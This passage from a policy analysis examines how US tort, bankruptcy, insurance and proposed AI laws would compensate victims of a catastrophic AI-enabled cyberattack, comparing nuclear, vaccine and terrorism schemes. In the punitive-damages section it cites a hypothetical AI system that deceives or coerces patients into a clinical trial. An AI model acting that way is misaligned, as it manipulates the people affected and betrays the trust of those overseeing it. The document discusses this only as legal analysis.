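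Johnson & Johnson, though solvent, also struggled to use a subsidiary's bankruptcy to limit what it paid. In 2021 it moved its liability for allegedly cancer-causing talc into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent and so was not in financial distress. A developer with $100 billion that tried the same thing after the original $4.25 billion judgment would probably face the same objection.

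### Releasing the owners from claims

Owners who take money out of a company before it fails may have to give it back. A court can generally undo transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, or longer under state law, if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got too little in return.

The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, tried to settle such claims together with victims' claims against family members. The Sacklers had taken about $11 billion out of the company before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They offered to pay about $4.3 billion over several years in exchange for an order protecting them from all opioid lawsuits, according to Midpage's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*. The Congressional Research Service reports that thousands of victims objected. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan anyway, a district judge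 threw it out, and an appeals court reinstated it after the family raised its offer to as much as $6 billion.

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law does not let a court release someone who is not bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Sacklers wanted a benefit "usually reserved for debtors", as quoted in ABI's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*. A bankrupt company gets that benefit by making nearly all its assets available to creditors, which the family had not done. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that without the release the settlement would collapse and victims might get little.

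In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in which the Sackler family pays up to $7 billion and only claimants who agree to it give up their right to sue. Kavanaugh's fear that the settlement would collapse for good was reasonable, but the Sacklers evidently still had enough to lose in court to make a deal worthwhile. Victims did have to wait longer for their money.

After an AI catastrophe, the ruling would matter most to founders, directors and business partners whom victims could sue for their own conduct. A partner that helped build the agent might offer $50 billion for a complete release, but the bankruptcy court could not impose that release on victims who refused it. Ordinary shareholders would not need a release.

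### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that this leaves victims undercompensated and makes accidents more likely. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility has only $100 million to lose, so it may build a plant it should not build and spend too little on making it safe.

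Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, states the problem as a formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of harm given that spending, h the liability and A the company's assets. A company that is strictly liable chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, A)

The term min(h, A) is the smaller of h and A. If the company could pay any judgment, it would minimise x + p(x) × h and take the right amount of care for the harm it was liable for.

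Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve a 1 percent risk of the larger attack. Its value depends on whose losses count:

| What counts | Loss | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All victims' losses | $2,000 billion | $10 billion |
| The developer's liability | $425 billion | $2.1 billion |
| The developer's assets | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

The developer rejects the safeguard because it would save only $0.5 billion. The developer would need $200 billion of assets for the safeguard to break even. But most of the gap between $10 billion and $0.5 billion comes from the economic loss rule, not bankruptcy. The rule probably bars claims for most of the lost business, so even a developer with unlimited money would ignore those losses if it considered only its liability. The $10 billion figure is somewhat too high, because a customer who cannot buy from one shop may buy from another.

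Negligence law can work better than strict liability here. Consider a cheaper safeguard that costs $0.8 billion and also halves the risk. Under strict liability, it is still worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, so the developer would not buy it. But if a court would treat a developer with the safeguard as having taken reasonable care, buying it removes the whole expected liability, which is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The developer therefore buys it. Shavell makes this point in general terms. It counts against strict liability, but it assumes that courts can identify the right safeguard, and victims of a careful developer would receive nothing under negligence law.

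Second, A should include more than cash. Shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose the full $425 billion, so they would want it to buy the $1 billion safeguard. The judgment-proof argument is therefore much weaker for a highly valued developer than it would be if only cash counted. The argument becomes stronger if investors lose confidence and the company's value falls, which may also be when its managers are tempted to take risks to save it.

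There is good evidence of the problem in other industries. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, small producers cut output and their environmental records improved substantially. Small AI companies that can reach many customers with little capital resemble those producers more closely than Google does.

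### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

One remedy is to make companies buy liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, the premium is $5,000, which gives them more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

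Insurance encourages a developer to be more careful if the insurer can observe its precautions and lower its premium for them. Otherwise, insurance makes the developer less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. Even an accident that bankrupts the developer then costs it less than it would have without insurance, because it has already spent some of its wealth on the premium.

The alternative to compulsory insurance is to allow only companies with a minimum level of assets into the market. This does not weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but it shuts out small companies whose products would do more good than harm. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and that either policy may be better when they cannot.

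*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2024 workshop paper by Amir, Chriki and Omer, proposes insurance for companies that sell AI legal advice, with premiums that depend on performance. An insurer could plausibly check how often such a service gives wrong answers, but it would find it much harder to estimate how likely an agent is to help with an unprecedented cyberattack.

In the running example, a modest insurance requirement would get some money to victims but do little to prevent the attack. The start-up could spend $1 million on identity checks that would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. If it had a $50 million policy, an insurer that priced the risk fairly would reduce its premium by only $50,000 (0.001 × $50 million), so the start-up would still not pay for the checks. The discount would match the cost of the checks only if the policy covered about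 $1 billion, twenty times the most that AIUC, a specialist insurer, offers one customer.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurance policy would cover the $325 billion that the larger attack leaves unpaid. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he explains that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

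Suppose a model creates a 0.1 percent risk of the larger attack. The expected unpaid liability is

0.1% × $325 billion = $325 million

If there is a 10 percent chance that the same flaw will first cause a smaller accident that ends in a successful lawsuit, the court should add

$325 million / 10% = $3.25 billion

to the ordinary compensation. The developer then expects to pay 10 percent of $3.25 billion, which equals the $325 million it would otherwise ignore. It can also afford the award, unlike the $425 billion judgment.

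Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a fuller formula for what each claimant would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, here $325 million. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If the accident would cost $50 million and had a 10 percent chance of happening, CP is $50 million and CT is $5 million, so the award is 10 times N, or $3.25 billion. Weil also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, but the formula doesn't work with that figure. CT would be $50 million and the award only $325 million, so the developer would expect to pay a tenth of what it should.

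The last term depends on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. The elasticity EP is 1 if precautions that halve the accident risk also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average across all the compensable harms. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives or coerces patients into joining a clinical trial because it cannot recruit enough honestly. That accident would justify a much larger award than a wrong answer about a drug dose, because deception is a clearer sign that the system might do something far worse.

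The elasticity term is meant to address an objection that Weil accepts in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A developer facing huge awards after minor accidents might prevent those accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The term reduces that temptation only if jurors can estimate the elasticity, and they would have almost no data.

Estimating N is just as hard. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe, estimate how likely it is to do so, and add up the expected harm. They would have to base their estimates on what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. If the claimant's expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent and the developer's expert puts it at 0.001 percent, the award could be $3.25 billion or $32.5 million, depending on which expert the jury believes. Jurors seldom have to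 choose between experts who disagree about the risk of an event that has never happened, though they often do so on other questions.

The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first as a warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such an accident. If the chance of a smaller accident were 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the necessary award would be $325 billion, which the developer could not pay either.

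American constitutional law is probably the biggest obstacle to very large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The calculation requires $3.25 billion in punitive damages on top of $50 million in compensation, a ratio of 65 to one. A ratio of nine to one would allow $450 million, about 14 percent of that amount.

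In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court said that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of the catastrophes Weil describes would be outside the case. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But *Philip Morris* also said that the potential harm must be harm to the claimant. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness too, while Weil wants them to be available without either. A legislature could drop that requirement, but not the constitutional limit in *Philip Morris*.

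### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurers could make frontier developers safer, but not mainly because developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages they owe). Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance but did not fund the research.

He tests whether each company could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company:

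- **Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon** could pay easily, with net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions.
- **Smaller developers** such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt.
- **Anthropic** might too, but was more likely than the other start-ups to be able to raise the money.
- **OpenAI** probably lacked the cash, and its investors might either put in more or rush to get out.
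- **xAI** looked safer than its revenue suggested, because it had valuable chips and Elon Musk's backing.

The answer on xAI gives too much weight to Musk's wealth, which Trout puts at $374 billion. Because of limited liability, victims could not normally make him use it to pay claims against the company.

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are now out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, although investors had valued it at $183 billion three months before the article appeared. By late 2026 Anthropic had about $264 billion available, so a $20 billion payment would use less than 8 percent of that. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026. Both companies could probably now pass the test, which strengthens Trout's conclusion that the largest developers are not judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim.

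The test is weak evidence of what would happen in a larger catastrophe. Even if Anthropic used all $264 billion, it could pay only 62% of a $425 billion judgment, and its suppliers' claims would reduce that further. Alphabet could pay the full judgment in about two years from its savings and the cash its business brings in, if that income did not fall and it stopped building data centres.

### When insurers reduce harm

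Trout thinks other pressures distort developers' decisions more. Companies racing for market share have little to gain from research into rare disasters, and rivals can copy whatever they discover. One careless developer can ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant did for nuclear power. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman would behave very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash.

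Insurers can counteract these pressures by inspecting customers, refusing to cover dangerous practices and paying for safety research. They can also do harm, for example if an insurer finds it cheaper to help its customers avoid liability than to help them avoid accidents. From studies of other industries, Trout concludes that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when:

- they cover a few large customers against catastrophes, which makes close inspection worth the cost
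- they specialise in one industry, or are mutuals, meaning that their customers own them
- few competitors can copy their safety research or undercut them
- liability is clear, stable and preferably strict

Trout's best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Its inspections did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, which happened when it was already insuring the industry. Afterwards, plant operators created an institute to inspect one another and a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members. Trout says this arrangement, helped by a federal regulator that could revoke licences, raised safety standards across the industry.

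He expects little from a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers and learn about the risks only as claims came in, while the biggest developers would use captives. He would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure. Captives would not count, so the one OpenAI considered would not meet his requirement.

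Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of such cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. He expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would make insurers share the risk in a pool if developers did not form one. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic or OpenAI could afford.

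An extra $2 billion of cover would raise recovery for victims of the larger attack by less than half a cent on the dollar, so the case for the law depends almost entirely on whether it prevents accidents. A mutual insurer would have the best access to engineers who understand the models, but its owners would be the three or four companies it was supposed to discipline, and they might prefer lenient inspections. Trout recognises a related danger under negligence law, where a monopoly insurer may avoid safety research because it would raise the standard of reasonable care for all its customers. Strict liability would remove that reason for avoiding research.

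### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance, arguing that insurers did little to improve their customers' security because they could not measure how well protected each company was. Premiums depended mostly on facts such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved little.

After a breach, insurers often brought in lawyers to direct the investigation, because communications with lawyers can be kept from claimants. Schwarcz and Wolff, working with Daniel Woods, found that these lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong or how to fix it. This reduced the insurer's legal risk but made it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

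Trout replies that an insurer does not need to price every precaution, because it can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic one. Cyber insurers have done this with companies that lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would make the developer pay something for the risk of growing too fast.

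Trout also points out that cyber insurers have stayed profitable through major attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums that year. This is good evidence that insurers can protect themselves, but not that they protect anyone else. By his own standard, a figure below 40 percent suggests that they were charging too much. He acknowledges that their profits also reflect exclusions for catastrophes and are weak evidence of how well they price each customer's risk.

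Frontier AI has far fewer companies to insure than the cyber insurance market, which helps his case. An insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to study each one, but an insurer with four customers and $2 billion at stake on each could keep engineers at all of them. Those engineers would still need developers to give them access to unreleased models and records of near misses. Under negligence law, those records could help claimants prove carelessness, so both the developer and its insurer would have reason not to disclose them.

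## Laws that would widen, limit or pool liability

Congress has passed no law on who must compensate the victims of a frontier model, but federal and state legislators have proposed changes that would widen or limit developers' liability. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. A claimant could win by proving that the harm resulted from:

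- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- a broken promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse

Liability for a defect would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer had taken "all possible care". Because of the words "or misuse", the developer could not escape liability to the victims of the cyberattack just by pointing out that a criminal had broken its rules.

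The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury" and does not require physical damage. That would remove the economic loss rule for anyone entitled to sue, but the bill gives that right only to the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. If the same reading applied here, a waiter could claim a week's wages lost because his restaurant could not take cards, but the company that owned the restaurant could not claim its lost sales.

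A company could reply that the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and that its definition of a claimant includes corporations. If courts agreed, the recoverable losses from the cyberattack could rise from $5 billion to as much as $20 billion. Otherwise, companies would still bear most of the $15 billion in lost business and would have only their existing claims under state law.

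The bill would leave developers several defences. A claimant alleging careless design would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design. Developers would not have to warn of risks that they could not have foreseen or that were obvious to users, though the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a child. They would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's unauthorised changes. Complying with a safety regulation would count in a developer's favour but would not defeat the claim.

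The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. OpenAI's arbitration clause and Anthropic's $100 liability cap would probably be unenforceable. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and they could sue over harm that happened before the law passed.

A deployer would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. After the hundredfold attack, that would add at most $10 million in compensation, because that is all the start-up has. The rule would be far more useful when a large company deploys a model from a small or foreign developer, and it would give that company a reason to check whether the developer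 could pay damages.

### The SAFE AI Act and other drafts

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Such a rule would fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because it could avoid the obstacles that hacking statutes and the economic loss rule create. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the cyberattack in the running example. The agent did what the criminal wanted, so the rule would apply only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer.

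The sponsors have said more about government enforcement than about compensation. In its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Maloy is the act's only Republican sponsor, and its two main rivals have none.

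In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a separate draft liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents.

Advocacy groups are also writing bills for the states. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has published one that declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model "abnormally dangerous". Judges would no longer have to apply the *Restatement*'s factors to decide this, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, victims could bring class actions, and contracts that make other companies indemnify a frontier developer would be void, so the start-up in the running example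 would owe the developer nothing under its indemnity.

A narrower Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, would classify chatbots as products under liability law, according to EPIC (2026), the privacy group whose model bill it follows. It would settle in Illinois whether chatbots are products, a question OpenAI is contesting in California.

### State laws that punish without compensating

The frontier AI laws that states have passed do little for victims. California's SB 53, a transparency act, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish the required documents, break their own framework, fail to report a serious incident or make false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but the act gives injured people no claim.

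New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but does not let victims sue under it. Illinois copied the RAISE Act's penalties in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law adds annual independent audits for large developers from 2028.

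If the developer in the running example had broken the Illinois law ten times, it would owe at most $28 million, or about 0.14 percent of the $20 billion in losses. These laws are more likely to help victims by producing documents they can use in an ordinary tort suit.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, under which private bodies licensed by the state would certify AI models. An early version made certification a defence against claims for injury and property damage. A later one only created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which claimants could rebut with evidence. In the running example, the early version could have reduced the $4.25 billion judgment to nothing, while the later one would have made it harder for the claimants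 to win.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal proposal, would offer developers conditional protection from liability in return for disclosing how they train and evaluate their models. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer that exchange.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, went furthest in limiting liability. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. The bill lists what the protocol must describe but sets no standard for how safe the model must be.

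A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A careless developer that would owe compensation for 99 deaths might therefore owe nothing for 100. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model "with no meaningful human intervention". The $3 billion of ruined equipment in the running example passes the threshold, but the shield might still not apply, because a criminal directed the agent. The developer would have a better claim to protection if the criminal had given the agent a single instruction and then left it unsupervised.

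Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and it was still in a Senate committee in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The legislature then passed SB 315, which provides for audits and penalties.

Supporters of safe harbours want developers to know in advance what the law requires. After a disaster, jurors may think that any precaution the developer skipped was obviously necessary, and juries in different states may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A company cannot easily train a separate model for each state. A certificate settles before release whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and a small developer can show it to investors and insurers.

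Safe harbours that protect developers in return for disclosure could also encourage them to keep better records, including of near misses, despite the risk that claimants will use those records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure.

The case against is that a complete defence removes the reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a certified developer could spend another $10 million to cut the chance of the cyberattack from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. If it were otherwise liable, it would save

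0.005 × $4.25 billion = $21 million

in expected damages, so it would buy the extra protection. With a complete defence it would save nothing. And if the attack happened anyway, patients would bear losses that the developer could easily have paid.

Much therefore depends on the standard, and the tests that a good standard needs may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on this ground, saying that its evaluations and audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Until they do, a rebuttable presumption is much easier to defend than immunity, because it lets a victim show that the certificate was wrong.

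SB 3444 would have made immunity especially easy to get. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when the law deals with highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". They are right about the bill's incentives, because it would have removed liability for carelessness in the cases where the harm was greatest.

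### Federal preemption

Congress can also limit liability by preempting, or overriding, state law. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws.

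A federal law that overrides a state's AI safety statute does not necessarily stop an injured person from suing for negligence. That depends on the law's wording, as two Supreme Court cases about medicine show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the device, and the device statute overrode state "requirements" that differed from its own. The Court held that these requirements included duties under tort law, so the claim failed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Regulators had approved the drug's label, but the drug statute had no clause overriding state requirements, and she kept her award.

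An AI licensing law with the *Riegel* wording could therefore end most tort claims over approved models, even if nobody in Congress mentioned victims during the debate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, but Hashim and colleagues report that it does not preempt stronger state laws, and neither do the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

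In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other consumer and safety groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. A single federal reporting rule is justified because, as supporters of preemption argue, 50 sets of safety reports and audits would cost money without making anyone safer. That reasoning does not justify taking away a patient's right to compensation.

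### What developers have asked for

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, when a spokesperson said its approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A month later, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules across the country.

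That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text. SB 3444 requires developers to publish protocols and reports only as a condition of the shield, so without the shield there would be almost nothing left to support. OpenAI's new position is significant because the testimony would probably be quoted against the company if it asked another state for the same immunity. In March 2025 it had also asked the White House for relief from state AI rules for companies that cooperate with the federal government.

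Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That position is consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In the letter, Anthropic favored less enforcement before any harm and more liability after a catastrophe. It wanted the quality of a developer's safety plan to count as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315.

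In Washington, however, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's positions are compatible if the preemption would leave tort law alone, which depends on the final wording.

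Google and Meta have focused on misuse by others. Google told the White House in 2025 that developers often have little ability to see or control how customers use their models, and should not be responsible for customers' misuse. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly because it feared liability for what people did with its open-weight models. Each company's argument suits its business, since Google sells access to deployers and Meta has published weights that it cannot recall.

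### How the nuclear industry pools its liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines a limit on liability with a guarantee that some money will be available. Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants when a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. With about 95 reactors taking part, the money comes in these layers:

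| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The operator's insurer | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions after an accident | Every reactor's operator, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent, if claims and legal costs require it | The same operators | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.3 billion |
| Losses above the total | Congress decides | No guaranteed amount |

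Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident too large for the first. Each then owes at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so paying the full contribution could take nearly seven years. Regulators require operators to show that they could pay one year's instalment.

The money covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims do not have to work out which company to pursue. After a serious release of radiation, the operator must give up many of its usual defences, which makes its liability close to strict. Federal courts handle the claims together, and once it appears they may exceed the limit, a judge must approve a plan for sharing the money.

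The total also caps what the companies owe. If damages exceed the cap, the act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, which could include charging the industry more, but Congress does not have to approve any particular sum. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the act in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because it gave victims an assured fund and simpler claims in exchange for the cap.

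No American accident has drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has reached several times the size of the whole American pool.

### A pool for the hundredfold attack

In the hundredfold version of the running example, victims lose $2,000 billion and the developer owes $425 billion. Suppose that five developers belong to a pool and that each has to contribute after a catastrophe, including the one responsible. The first layer is $0.5 billion of insurance, as for a nuclear site. The result depends on the contributions and on whether the pool caps the developer's own liability:

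| Arrangement | Victims receive | Share of the $425 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | $100.3 billion | 24% |
| $158 million from each developer, with a cap | $1.3 billion | 0.3% |
| $20 billion from each developer, with a cap | $100.5 billion | 24% |
| $20 billion from each developer, without a cap | $180.5 billion | 42% |

Copying the nuclear amounts would leave victims much worse off, because five developers cannot raise what 95 reactors can and the cap would protect nearly all of the responsible developer's $100 billion. Even if each developer contributed $20 billion, a capped pool would pay almost exactly what victims could have collected without one. It would mainly move $80 billion of the cost from the developer that caused the attack to its four rivals.

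Without a cap, the responsible developer would use up its $100 billion, its rivals would add $80 billion and the insurer would also contribute, but victims would still be owed $244.5 billion. They would also bear $1,575 billion of losses for which the developer was not liable, mostly because of the economic loss rule. Overall, they would recover 9 cents for each dollar they lost unless taxpayers paid more. To cover the whole judgment, each of the five developers would have to contribute about $85 billion.

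The cap would also reduce the developer's reason to be careful. With a $20 billion cap, halving a 1 percent risk of the attack would be worth only $0.1 billion to the developer, instead of $0.5 billion. Its rivals would gain the other $0.4 billion, so they would have good reason to inspect its safeguards and demand better ones. The pool would need the power to do both, and competition authorities would need to ensure that the companies did not use inspections to share commercial secrets or keep newcomers out.

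An AI pool would need several other things that the nuclear industry has. Nobody can run an American reactor without a licence, so no operator can refuse to contribute. AI developers need no such licence, and a foreign company that publishes its weights might never pay. Reactors are similar enough for a flat charge, but equal contributions could bankrupt a small AI developer that poses little risk. The charge should probably rise with the capability and use of a company's models. A catastrophe might make customers abandon every developer at once, so the law would have to require security for the contributions, such as letters of credit.

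An uncapped pool is a better model for AI than a pool with a liability cap like the nuclear industry's. Congress accepted the nuclear cap to persuade companies to enter an industry that barely existed. AI developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap, so the public would gain much less by offering one.

### Vaccine injuries and terrorism

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program compensates victims without requiring them to prove fault. Since 1988 it has paid more than $5 billion, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Claimants file in a federal court against the government rather than the manufacturer. If their injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

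A scheme like the one for vaccine injuries might suit repeated injuries from chatbots. A charge of $1 a month on 100 million subscriptions would raise $1.2 billion a year, enough for 4,800 awards of $250,000. But the vaccine scheme's official table of injuries depends on decades of medical research, and nobody has comparable evidence about which suicides a chatbot caused. Families might also lose the right to sue over defective design, which is the main claim many of them are making against OpenAI. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the vaccine law bars such claims.

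For a catastrophe, the fund would be far too small. The same charge would take about 354 years to raise $425 billion.

Terrorism reinsurance relies on taxpayers instead. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the losses once the industry's total passes $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums and $7 billion of losses would pay the first $2 billion and $1 billion of the remaining $5 billion, and the government would pay the other $4 billion. The government can recover some of its money later through a surcharge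 on policyholders.

Unlike the other two approaches, this one would support the victims' own insurance against AI harm, so a shop with the right policy could recover lost sales without suing anyone or overcoming the economic loss rule. Congress would first have to make insurers offer AI cover, which would reverse many of the exclusions they introduced in 2026. Somebody would also have to decide quickly whether AI had caused a disaster. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify an attack, and no secretary has ever done so, even for the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

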